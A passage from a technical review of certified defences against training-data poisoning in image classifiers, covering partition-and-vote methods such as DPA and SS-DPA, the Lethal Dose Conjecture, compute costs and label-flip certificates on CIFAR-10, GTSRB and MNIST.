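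Liu and colleagues tried seven values of m from 10 to 1,000 and kept the one with the largest ACPS on validation images. On CIFAR-10, a deep network trained from scratch on all the data was 95.3% accurate, while the bagged version with the largest ACPS was 56.6% accurate. Part of this loss comes from the range of values they tried, since even the largest subsample held only 2% of the training set. But ACPS leaves out misclassified images, so choosing m by ACPS alone does not directly penalise low accuracy, and the procedure therefore needs an accuracy floor.

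### The cost of training and running more models

If every base classifier has the same network architecture, classifying an image with k of them takes k times as much computation as with one. In training, each network sees only 1/k of the data, so the total number of images processed stays the same if the number of passes does.

Wang and Feizi reduce the computation by dividing the width of every layer by the square root of k. The computation in most layers is proportional to the number of input features times the number of output features, so it grows with the square of the width. With k = 16, each network has a quarter of the width and needs about a sixteenth of the computation, so all 16 together should need about as much as the original. They timed this on ImageNet64 with one graphics card. The last column gives the time to classify all 50,000 validation images in batches of 512.

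| k | Base width | Total training time | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s |

Training 16 narrow networks takes 45% less time than training the single wide one, but almost all of that saving comes by k = 7. Classification keeps getting slower as k increases. At k = 16 it takes 5.7 times as long as with one model, compared with the 16 times expected without narrowing.

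Wang and Feizi attribute the shortfall to the layers whose computing time grows only in proportion to the width. The first layer always receives the image's three colour channels, and the last always produces a score for each of a thousand classes. Across k networks, the combined computing time of such layers grows with the square root of k. That accounts for at most a fourfold increase at k = 16, so each network must also need some time that doesn't depend on width, such as the time to start each operation on the graphics card. The 16 networks took 119.4 seconds with batches of 128 images, which give the card less work at a time, and this also suggests a fixed time per network. With fewer classes the last layer is smaller, so narrowing the networks should continue to help down to smaller widths.

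The square-root rule does not work with the hundreds or thousands of partitions that DPA uses on small images. At k = 1,000, it would shrink a base width of 128 to 4. Levine and Feizi used the same network at every k, and each one they trained added a roughly constant overhead. On MNIST, 1,200 networks at 0.33 minutes each take 6.6 hours on one graphics card, and 3,000 networks at 0.27 minutes each take 13.5 hours. Several cards can share the training because the partitions are independent, but every new image must still pass through all 3,000 networks.

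## Does a learner that needs less data buy a larger certificate?

Choosing k well gets the most from a given base learner, but the margin formula, ρ ≈ NΔ(n)/2n, suggests that a better learner could increase the certificate further. If a new learner needs only 500 images to match the margin share that the old one reached with 1,000, the defender can use twice as many partitions and certify twice as many changes. Accuracy should not fall either, unless the new classifiers share more of their mistakes than the old ones did.

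### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang and colleagues, who derived that formula, also conjecture that no defence can do much better. Under their Lethal Dose Conjecture, if the best possible learner for a task needs n* clean examples to predict accurately, a defence with N training examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n* poisoned ones while staying accurate. The conjecture leaves the constant factor open. The number n* depends on the task, unlike the partition size n, which the defender chooses.

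The intuition comes from sampling. If N/n* of the N training examples are poisoned, a random draw of n* examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n* examples will often train on a poisoned one. This is not a proof, because a defence can examine all N examples together.

The formal version concerns a single test input $x_0$ with most likely label $y_0$. Write $f_D(x_0)$ for the prediction of a learner f trained on D, and $D_n$ for a set of n random clean examples. Then n* is the smallest n at which some plausible learner satisfies

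$$\Pr[f_{D_n}(x_0) = y_0] \ge \tau$$

for a fixed τ such as 0.9. The conjecture is that for every N and every plausible learner f, an attacker has a way T of altering the training set such that

$$\Pr[f_{T(D_N)}(x_0) = y_0] \le \frac{1}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,|T(D_N) - D_N| \le \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{n^*}\right) N$$

where C is the number of classes and |T(D) − D| counts insertions and removals. In words, the attacker can push accuracy on $x_0$ down to the level of guessing with an average of about N/n* changes. This attacker knows both the test input and the distribution of the clean data. The budget is an average over possible training sets, so the attacker may need more changes on some of them.

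The word "plausible" is needed to exclude learners that ignore their training data. A classifier that always answers "cat", for example, needs no examples to recognise a cat, and nobody can poison it. Wang and colleagues therefore define, for each task, which learners depend on the training data.

### A proof for matching clusters to labels

In the simplest task for which Wang and colleagues prove their bounds, the learner can already sort images into C clusters, one per class, but doesn't know which label belongs to which cluster. A learner with a perfect feature extractor would be in this position. Each training example comes from a random cluster and carries the correct label. A learner is plausible in this task if swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps the probabilities with which it predicts them.

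Consider clean learning first. The chance that n examples include none from the cluster of $x_0$ is $(1-1/C)^n$. The learner can then find the label only by elimination, which requires every other label to appear. If another label $y_1$ is missing too, swapping $y_0$ and $y_1$ leaves the training set unchanged, so a plausible learner must give both the same probability, at most one half. The chance that a particular second label is missing as well is $(1-1/(C-1))^n$. Together these give

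$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le 1 - \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1C\right)^n\left(1-\tfrac1{C-1}\right)^n = 1 - \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac2C\right)^n$$

With ten classes, a learner therefore needs at least 8 examples for a 90% chance of a correct answer. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of classes, C.

If the learner already does no better than guessing on $x_0$, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, some wrong label $y_1$ has a probability of at most 1/C, because the probabilities sum to one. The attacker swaps $y_0$ and $y_1$ throughout the training set. By the definition of a plausible learner, the correct label now gets the probability that $y_1$ had before, which is at most 1/C. The swap relabels about 2N/C examples, since that is roughly how many carry one of the two labels. If each relabelling counts as a removal plus an insertion, the attack takes about 4N/C changes.

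The clean-learning bound shows that n* is at least of order C, but the conjecture also needs n* to be at most of order C. Otherwise, the attack would need more than order N/n* poisoned examples. A learner that memorises the label of each cluster it has seen, and guesses at random for the others, gives this upper bound. With ten classes, it reaches 90% accuracy with 21 examples, so n* lies between 8 and 21.

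For 50,000 training examples in ten clusters, the swap requires 20,000 changes. DPA with the memorising learner and ten examples per partition certifies about 1,600 changes. Each base classifier has a 65% chance of having seen the right cluster, so the margin is 65% of the 5,000 votes. The attack and the certificate are both of order N/C, but the attack is about twelve times larger, and the best possible defence could lie anywhere between them.

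### Unrelated inputs and Gaussian classes

Instance memorisation is the opposite extreme. The M possible inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can predict the label of $x_0$ only if it has seen $x_0$. That takes on the order of M random examples. If the attacker deletes every copy of $x_0$, about N/M examples, the learner has to guess.

In isotropic Gaussian classification, each class is a round cloud of points with an unknown centre, and the right answer is the class whose centre is nearest to $x_0$. The attacker shifts the second-nearest cloud slightly, so that its centre becomes the nearest. Let δ be the total variation distance between the original and shifted clouds, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The attacker has to change a share δ of that class's examples, or δN/C in all. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from clean data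 takes at least on the order of C/δ examples.

Both Gaussian bounds come from pairing two distributions that require different answers at $x_0$. Examples can be drawn from the two in pairs whose members differ only with probability δ. With n clean examples, the two training sets are identical with probability at least 1 − nδ, so no learner can reliably tell the distributions apart until n is around 1/δ. An attacker with a training set from one distribution can replace each example with its partner from the other. This changes δN examples on average and makes the training set indistinguishable from a clean one drawn from the other distribution.

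### Why the conjecture would make DPA nearly optimal

If DPA uses the best possible learner on partitions of n* examples, and each base classifier is right with 90% probability, then any other class gets at most 10% of the votes on average. The correct class therefore leads by at least 80% of the votes on average, and the certified size is at least 0.4N/n*. If no defence can tolerate more than a constant times N/n*, none can beat DPA by more than a constant factor. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Finite Aggregation, which uses overlapping training subsets. If that limit holds, better voting rules could improve only the constant, and larger gains would have to come from learners that need less data.

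However, a constant factor can matter a lot in practice. DPA's median certified size on CIFAR-10 is 9, and a defence that raised it to 90 would be a breakthrough, but the two defences would count as equally good in this sense. The conjecture also doesn't give a usable ceiling for photographs, because nobody knows n* for CIFAR-10, and the number of images that any existing learner needs is only an upper bound on it.

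### Noisy labels

The proofs give a lower bound on the number of examples clean learning needs, and the true number can be far larger. For example, suppose people label blurred pictures of animals "cat" 55% of the time and "dog" 45% of the time, with nothing in the pictures to help them decide. A majority vote over n labels finds the more likely label, "cat", with 90% probability once n is about 160, and no learner that treats the two labels alike needs noticeably fewer. With 50,000 such pictures, N/n* is about 300. But "cat" leads by about 5,000 labels in the full training set, so a majority vote over all of them withstands nearly 5,000 insertions or removals, about 16 times N/n*.

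With a 51–49 split the factor is about 80, and it keeps growing as the split approaches 50–50. The formal statement allows noisy labels, but no single constant covers all these tasks, because a small lead is easily lost to chance in a small sample. The number of examples needed to detect a given percentage lead is proportional to one over its square, while the number of changes needed to overturn it is proportional to the lead itself. The Gaussian case has the same problem when two classes are close together, because clean learning then takes on the order of C/δ² examples, not C/δ.

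DPA still does well here, but only with partitions much smaller than n*. With 160 pictures per partition, it certifies about 125 changes. With one picture per partition, each base classifier repeats the label it was given, and DPA certifies about 2,500 changes, half of what a majority over the whole set can withstand. The best learner for a vote has the highest margin per training example, Δ(n)/n, and may not be the one that reaches high accuracy with the fewest examples.

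### Proofs about average error

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for a learner's average error over many test inputs. It covers tasks with two classes in which the attacker knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training examples. If the labels are free of noise, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension of the set of candidate classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible combination.

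A deterministic partition-and-vote scheme much like DPA achieves this error using about 7ηN partitions of at least 1/(7η) examples each. Hanneke and colleagues can cut the training set into consecutive blocks because their attacker only replaces examples and so can't move the others into different blocks.

This result fits the conjecture. In standard learning theory, reaching an error of ε without poisoning takes roughly d/ε clean examples. Keeping the error at ε under attack allows a poisoned share of order ε/d, or order N/n* examples. But the lower bound applies to the worst data distribution for a given set of classifiers, and real images may be easier. Hanneke and colleagues also report a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds. The guarantee is uninformative for neural networks, whose VC dimension is usually very large, because dη is already 1 when d = 1,000 and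 0.1% of the data is poisoned.

Deterministic learners, including DPA, do worse when labels are noisy. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force at least about twice the error of the best candidate classifier. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised learner can avoid this. Its error exceeds that of the best classifier by order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee a smaller excess. This guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers in advance.

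Reaching an excess error of ε without poisoning takes about d/ε² clean examples, and the new bound allows a poisoned share of about ε²/d, which gives the same N/n* scaling as before. This is consistent with the example of the blurred animals, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover labels split almost evenly, which a small attack can overturn, whereas the Lethal Dose Conjecture makes a separate claim about each input.

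The learner that achieves this bound picks one classifier at random from a set of candidates, with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's error on the whole training set. It doesn't take a vote among models trained on small samples. Chornomaz and colleagues explain that training on a small random subsample works when there is a single input to predict but falls short of their bound in general, because an ordinary learner may change its output after a few well-chosen changes to its training data. This theory therefore supports partition voting more strongly when labels are clean than when they are noisy.

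### Stronger augmentation

Wang and colleagues tested their argument in practice by giving DPA a more data-efficient base learner. Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images, so that it learns to ignore differences that don't affect the label. Levine and Feizi had used only simple augmentation such as random cropping. Wang and colleagues replaced it with AutoAugment, which rotates, shears or recolours images according to a fixed list, called a policy, that sets how often and how strongly to apply each distortion. They kept the Network-in-Network model but also changed the training schedule.

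| Setting | Baseline | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 16 |
| Passes through the data, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 600 |
| Passes through the data, GTSRB | 200 | 1,000 |
| Weight updates for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | about 1,600 | about 38,000 |

They first trained single networks on 1/k of each dataset, with k from 50 to 500. The new learner needed half as much data as the baseline to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB.

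They then built full DPA ensembles, raising k until the base classifiers were about as accurate as those in the baselines. The baselines had 50, 100 and 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, and 50 and 100 on GTSRB. At similar certified accuracy, DPA could withstand roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

The margin formula predicts gains of about this size. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee an equal margin, because the new networks could have shared more of their mistakes, but the results suggest this wasn't a serious problem. The certified numbers of changes on CIFAR-10 are still small, since doubling the baseline's median of 9 gives 18, or 0.036% of the training set.

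The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from augmentation. With 1,000 images, the new schedule makes about 24 times as many weight updates, and Wang and colleagues report neither error bars nor a run that combines the new schedule with the old augmentation. This uncertainty matters most on GTSRB, where the baseline's accuracy collapses between 50 and 100 partitions. If the old schedule fails on small partitions, longer training could account for much of the tripling. AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes could also have helped, since Levine and Feizi suspected that uneven lighting caused the collapse.

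The cause matters less to a defender, because the training schedule is part of the base learner and the certificate holds either way. However, training takes more compute, because the learner processes each image three times as often on CIFAR-10 and five times as often on GTSRB.

The origin of the augmentation policies is a more serious concern. AutoAugment finds its policies by automatically searching for distortions that improve accuracy on a particular dataset. Wang and colleagues used the policy named for CIFAR-10 in one of their two CIFAR-10 versions, and that policy was therefore very likely tuned on labelled CIFAR-10 images. All k base classifiers use the same policy, so an attacker who could influence the search might affect every vote at once. DPA's proof assumes the policy is fixed, so it doesn't cover such an attack.

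The gain doesn't depend on that policy, though. On CIFAR-10, a policy found for ImageNet also roughly doubled the certified size. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues used only a policy found for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A defender can use a policy tuned on another dataset, provided the attacker had no influence over it.

### A neighbour classifier on gradient features

If the conjecture is true, a defence that clearly beats DPA must be using a more data-efficient learner, and DPA should match it when given the same learner. Wang and colleagues tested this on a result by Jia, Cao and Gong, who had certified nearest-neighbour classifiers in a paper separate from their work on bagging. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers tolerated far more poisoned examples than DPA with neural networks,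 as long as low clean accuracy was acceptable.

The nearest-neighbour classifiers measured similarity with histograms of oriented gradients. These features, which researchers designed by hand in 2005, record the directions of the edges in each part of an image. They let a classifier compare shapes without first learning from pixels what an edge is, as DPA's networks had to.

Wang and colleagues gave DPA a base learner that uses the same features. In each partition, it finds all training images within a fixed distance r of the test image and returns their most common label. If there are no such images, it casts no vote. With this learner, DPA was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences.

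This supports the view that the features made the difference, but it is weak evidence for the conjecture. When partitions are so small that each contains at most one image within distance r, every neighbour casts exactly one vote. DPA then gets the same vote count as a radius-neighbour classifier on the full dataset, so similar robustness is almost guaranteed. The comparison also covers only one dataset, in a range where clean accuracy is low.

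Hand-designed features do have one clear advantage for certification. The rule for computing them is fixed in advance and involves no training, so an attacker who poisons the training set can't change it.

### Several networks per partition

A defender can also make better use of each partition by training several networks on it. Networks trained on the same images can vote "truck" with one random seed and "car" with another. Boosted DPA, which Rezaei and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer of their paper, reduces this randomness. It trains d networks on each partition with different seeds and averages the scores they give to each class. The class with the highest average gets the partition's single vote.

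The certificate still holds because the d networks that produce each vote all train on the same partition and, with fixed seeds, count as one deterministic base learner. The k/2 limit also stays the same.

Rezaei and colleagues mainly promote boosted DPA with their run-off vote, but they also report results with the ordinary vote. The table gives certified accuracy under the ordinary vote with d = 16, at the smallest and largest attack sizes they report for each setting. Finite Aggregation, in the last column, trains the same total number of networks and so needs about as much compute.

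| Dataset | k | Attack size | Plain DPA | Boosted DPA | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 32.4% | 41.3% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.1% | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 10 | 44.3% | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 60 | 9.3% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 82.7% |
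| GTSRB | 50 | 22 | 37.7% | 48.6% | 35.5% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 5 | 46.2% | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 30 | 12.8% | 16.2% | 13.8% |

Boosting adds at most 3 points at the smallest attack sizes but up to 11 at the largest. To certify 22 changes with 50 partitions, the vote must be almost unanimous, so a few votes for other classes caused by an unlucky seed can prevent certification. Averaging removes some of these votes. At the largest attack sizes, boosted DPA also beats Finite Aggregation in every setting, so improving the base classifiers works better than adding more overlapping ones for the same training compute. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' advice to look for better learners.

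On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, increasing d from 16 to 32 raises certified accuracy at 20 changes from 26.0% to 47.0%. This jump needs caution, because the same increase never adds more than 0.7 points on GTSRB, and going from 8 networks to 16 adds at most 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions. It may be an error or the result of an unreported change in training. Rezaei and colleagues' claim of gains of up to 27 points over earlier methods depends on this result. Without that row of their table, their largest gain over Finite Aggregation is about 14 points, including the contribution of the run-off vote.

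Boosting also takes a lot of computation for what it adds to the typical certificate. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and 16 networks in each, the median certified size rises from 9 to about 10, and every new image has to pass through 800 networks. Wang and colleagues' learner roughly doubles the certified size with about 100 networks. A defender could use both methods, because each changes only what happens inside a partition.

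## What do unlabelled training images add?

If the attacker can change labels but not images, a base classifier can also learn from the images outside its partition, without their labels. Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA does this. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, every base classifier learns from all 50,000 images but from the labels of only 50.

A network can learn from unlabelled photographs which images resemble each other. It then needs labels only to name groups of images it can already tell apart, which takes far fewer labels than learning everything from raw pixels.

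### The steps of SS-DPA

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal them out in that order, so that the first partition gets the images ranked 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on. Partition sizes then differ by at most one image.
3. Train one encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, on all the images without their labels.
4. In each partition, train a small classifier on the features and labels of that partition's images.
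5. Classify a new image by a vote among the k classifiers, and compute the certified size from the vote margin with the same formula as in DPA.

Flipping a label doesn't change the image, so the sorted order, the partitions and the encoder stay the same. The flip affects only the small classifier trained on that label and can change only one vote, so the certified size is a number of flips. DPA can't assign images to partitions by sorted order, because an inserted image would shift that order.

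The proof holds only if retraining reproduces the same encoder, so Levine and Feizi sort the images and fix the random seed before this step too. The proof also assumes that no image occurs twice, which they checked for their datasets. A defender with duplicates can treat the copies as one image with a set of labels. All the copies then go to the same partition, and any change to their labels counts as one flip.

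### One encoder for all partitions

The encoder learns from a task that needs no labels. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi use RotNet, which learns to tell whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they use SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, while giving copies of different images dissimilar features.

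Many effective semi-supervised methods mix labelled and unlabelled images throughout training. In SS-DPA, each of the k base classifiers would have to process the whole training set. At k = 1,000 on CIFAR-10, 1,000 networks would each train on 50,000 images instead of 50. Levine and Feizi therefore chose methods that use the unlabelled images only once, before using any labels, so that all partitions can share the result.

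On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the base classifiers are linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the output of the fixed encoder. At k = 1,000, each probe takes 0.33 minutes to train, so training all of them on one graphics processor takes five and a half hours. DPA's networks take about five hours to train at the same k. The SS-DPA time excludes training the encoder, which takes 1,000 passes through the images. Classification should take much less computation than in DPA because a new image passes through one deep network and k small probes instead of k deep networks.

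### Accuracy and certified size

The last two columns of this table count label flips.

| Dataset | k | Labels per partition | Base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified size | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 25 |
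| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 | 50 |
| GTSRB | 200 | 196 | 91.5% | 96.3% | 99 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 200 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1,500 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raises the median certified size almost sixteenfold. Over the same range, DPA loses 25.6 points of clean accuracy, and it has no median certified size at 1,000 partitions.

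The k/2 limit explains why splitting is so cheap here. With 50 partitions the median CIFAR-10 image is at the limit, and with 250 it is one flip short, so on at least half of the test images practically all the classifiers agree on the right class. While they agree, the certificate can grow only if there are more of them, and doubling k doubles it. GTSRB behaves this way up to 200 partitions. (Strictly, the tie rule takes one flip off a unanimous vote for any class but the first. The reported 25 is therefore probably the attack size at which certified accuracy drops below half, not the last size that half of the images withstand.)

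Agreement starts to weaken at the finest splits. The median image's margin share is about 78% on CIFAR-10 at k = 1,000 and 88% on GTSRB at k = 400. But going from 250 to 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10 reduces the partition size by a factor of 4 and the margin share by a factor of only 1.3, so the certificate still more than triples. The best k for the median image may well be above 1,000, but Levine and Feizi did not test larger values.

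The 392 flips on CIFAR-10 are 0.8% of the training set, and the 176 flips on GTSRB are 0.4%. Levine and Feizi point out that GTSRB's classes are much smaller. Its 176 flips equal 19% of the images in an average class, compared with 8% for the 392 flips on CIFAR-10.

### How much of the gain comes from the unlabelled images

A linear probe trained on 50 labelled photographs reaches 75.8% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for a DPA network trained from scratch on 1,000. By this measure, the new base learner needs less than a twentieth of the labels, which fits the argument that more data-efficient learners give larger certificates.

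Part of the gain could come from the architecture, because DPA used the Network-in-Network model and SS-DPA used a ResNet-18, which is newer and deeper. Levine and Feizi don't report DPA with a ResNet-18, but a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 50 photographs is unlikely to come close to 76%.

MNIST allows a cleaner test because RotNet's encoder and the classifier on top of it form the same Network-in-Network model that DPA uses. Levine and Feizi also ran SS-DPA with DPA's hash instead of the sorted order, which separates the effect of the unlabelled images from the effect of equal partition sizes.

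| MNIST, median certified size | k = 1,200 | k = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 448 | 509 |
| SS-DPA with DPA's hash | 460 | 606 |
| SS-DPA with equal partitions | 485 | 645 |

With 50 digits per partition, the unlabelled images add 12 flips and equal partitions add 25. With 20 digits per partition, the unlabelled images add 97 and equal partitions add 39. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. The unlabelled images therefore help more when labels are scarcer, but the gain is still modest compared with CIFAR-10. One reason is that a network can learn a lot about digits from 50 labelled examples, which leaves less for unlabelled ones to add. RotNet may also learn less useful features than SimCLR, but measuring how much each reason contributes would require running SimCLR on MNIST.

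Sharing an encoder also limits how much voting improves accuracy. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, the vote is only 1.8 points more accurate than its average member. If the encoder gives an image misleading features, nearly every linear classifier makes the same mistake. Giving each partition its own random seed changes clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points in every CIFAR-10 and GTSRB setting. Most of the errors that remain with 50 partitions therefore come from the features and the linear classifiers, and a coarser split would correct few of them.

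### Label flips are not insertions

If the attacker can only flip labels, SS-DPA is about forty times as robust as DPA on CIFAR-10. DPA's median of 9 then covers nine flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA.

Against an attacker who can insert images, DPA certifies 9 changes and SS-DPA certifies none. Every SS-DPA vote depends on an encoder whose training includes any inserted images, so even one can affect every vote, and the figure of 392 no longer holds.

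### Smoothing over random labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) presents the earlier certified defence against label flips, which doesn't split the data. In principle, the method flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this for all possible random flips and returns the most frequent answer. An attacker who flips a few labels barely changes the distribution of these noisy training sets, so the answer stays the same if its majority is large enough.

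For two classes, if the winning answer has probability p, the prediction withstands r flips as long as

$$r \le \frac{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

More noise shrinks the denominator, which helps the certificate, but it also makes the classifiers worse and lowers p. With q = 0.12, certifying 175 flips requires a majority so extreme that the losing answer has a probability of about $10^{-231}$, which no amount of trial training could establish.

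Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound on this probability instead. They restrict the classifier to linear least squares, so the prediction on a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend only on the images, so random flips add independent random terms to the sum, and a standard inequality bounds the chance that the sum falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The certificate has no failure probability, and the defender never has to train on noisy labels. However, only the encoder can be a deep network.

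On CIFAR-10, with q = 0.12, this method certifies half of the test images against 175 label flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Both defences use SimCLR features, so most of this gap probably comes from how they use the labels. Some of it may come from the features, since each team trained its own encoder and Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed their features to 128 numbers.

The comparison on MNIST is weaker evidence about the two certificates. Smoothing reaches less than 60% clean accuracy there and certifies fewer than half of the images against 200 flips, while SS-DPA reaches 93.9% and certifies at least half of them against 645. But Rosenfeld and colleagues gave their linear classifier only 30 features from independent component analysis, a classical statistical method, instead of features from a deep network. Much of SS-DPA's advantage could come from its better features.

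### One label per vote on the digits 1 and 7

Both teams also tested a much easier task, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, which has 13,007 training images of these two digits. Levine and Feizi gave each partition a single label, so k = N = 13,007.

The method first sorts the unlabelled images into two clusters, each around an average image. Each base classifier then holds one labelled image and needs no training. If the test image falls in the same cluster as the labelled image, the classifier returns that image's label. Otherwise, it returns the other label. The vote therefore depends only on how often each label occurs in each cluster.

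The result is 95.5% clean accuracy, and every correct prediction withstands 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. Smoothing's best certified accuracy at 2,000 flips is below 70%, even though Rosenfeld and colleagues used features from a network trained on the other eight digits.

The certificate is the same for every test image because the same votes decide which cluster gets which label. Its size implies that 551 training images, about 4%, are in the wrong cluster and vote against the rest. The certificate is also exact, since flipping 5,953 of the majority's labels would reverse the vote for all test images at once. Certified accuracy therefore does not understate accuracy under a worst-case attack here.

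This is close to the task for which Wang and colleagues proved their bounds, matching clusters to labels. The clustering method works because 1s and 7s form two separate groups even in raw pixels, unlike the classes in CIFAR-10. It also can't use labels to correct the clusters, so no number of correct labels would bring it up to the 99.1% that Rosenfeld and colleagues report for an undefended network on the same task.

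### Label-flip certificates in 2026

Mohgaonkar and colleagues count the flips needed to change each vote, using the encoders that Levine and Feizi trained. On CIFAR-10, they report a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. Both are well below SS-DPA's 392, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues define the median more generously. On MNIST, they certify 356 flips with 12 partitions but only 82 with 1,200, whereas SS-DPA certifies 485 with 1,200.

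Because the encoders are the same and the new method never certifies less than a plain vote count, the shortfall at large k must come from the base classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its labels. This makes each classifier harder to change when it has thousands of labels, but seems to leave narrow vote margins when it has only 50 labels. With weak regularisation, their median certified size on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to k. Their case against heavy partitioning therefore holds for strongly regularised base classifiers, but doesn't show that results with a few partitions are better than the best result with many.

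The new certificates do better against large attacks. With them, a single classifier trained on the unpartitioned CIFAR-10 training set certifies some test images against up to 1,000 flips, twice the limit for a vote among 1,000 models. However, computing an ensemble certificate takes between five seconds and two minutes per CIFAR-10 image, whereas SS-DPA only has to count votes.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the method scales to image datasets only by losing clean accuracy. Gosch is an author of both papers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues accept that their settings may not be the best for accuracy but call the results competitive. They also tried ordinary linear classifiers on SimCLR features, using the weight ranges of Sosnin and colleagues to calculate how many flips each could withstand. This certified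 more than counting votes did, but it needed so much computation that they tested only a few partitions.

### Semi-supervised training inside each partition

Levine and Feizi avoided joint training on labelled and unlabelled images because of the computation it requires, but other researchers have since used it in ensembles of the same form. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) splits the labels of CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 among "teacher" networks. Each teacher learns from its own labels and all the images using FixMatch, a semi-supervised method. In FixMatch, the partly trained network labels a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If it assigns that label a high probability, it is then trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy.

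Their aim is privacy. Each label influences only one teacher, so adding random noise to the vote can hide what any single label was. SS-DPA's certificate depends on the same limit on each label's influence. Without the noise, the teachers' vote would get the same certificate, provided that training is deterministic and the split ignores the labels. The certificate would not directly cover the final product, a "student" network that learns from the noisy votes.

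Unlike a fixed encoder, FixMatch can adapt the features to the classes, and it reaches high accuracy with very few labels. But every teacher has to train on the whole image set, so a thousand partitions would need a thousand full training runs. Each new image would again pass through a thousand deep networks.

Gosch and colleagues use joint training on graphs, where it takes less computation. In a typical task, a model predicts the subjects of research papers linked by citations, using each paper's text, its links and a few labelled examples. On one citation dataset with seven subjects, 281 partitions have an average of four labels each. Even with only 80 partitions, a plain vote gets close to 40% of the papers right, while one network trained without partitioning gets 79%.

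Their remedy creates extra labels inside each partition. It first spreads the partition's labels along the links to neighbouring papers and adds the most confident results for each subject to the training set. It then trains a network on the enlarged set, adds the network's most confident predictions as labels, and trains again. Each partition uses only its own extra labels, so a flipped label still affects only one vote, even if it produces many wrong labels there. Clean accuracy typically rises to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy falls more slowly as the number of flips grows.

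Labels need to be spread along links before the network is trained. Spreading requires no training, so it works with ten labels, while a network trained on ten labels makes poor guesses to learn from. The method also depends on linked papers usually sharing a subject. Photographs have no such links, so an image version would need another way to tell which examples belong together, such as the distance between their features in a shared encoder.

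## What does an encoder pretrained on other data add?

The encoder in SS-DPA learns from the same images that the attacker may have tampered with, so a single inserted image can affect every vote. A defender can avoid this by taking an encoder pretrained on other data, freezing its weights, and training only a linear probe on each partition or subsample. Inserting, removing or altering training examples then doesn't change the encoder, and each poisoned example affects only the probes trained on it. The certificates of DPA and bagging therefore hold against general poisoning again.

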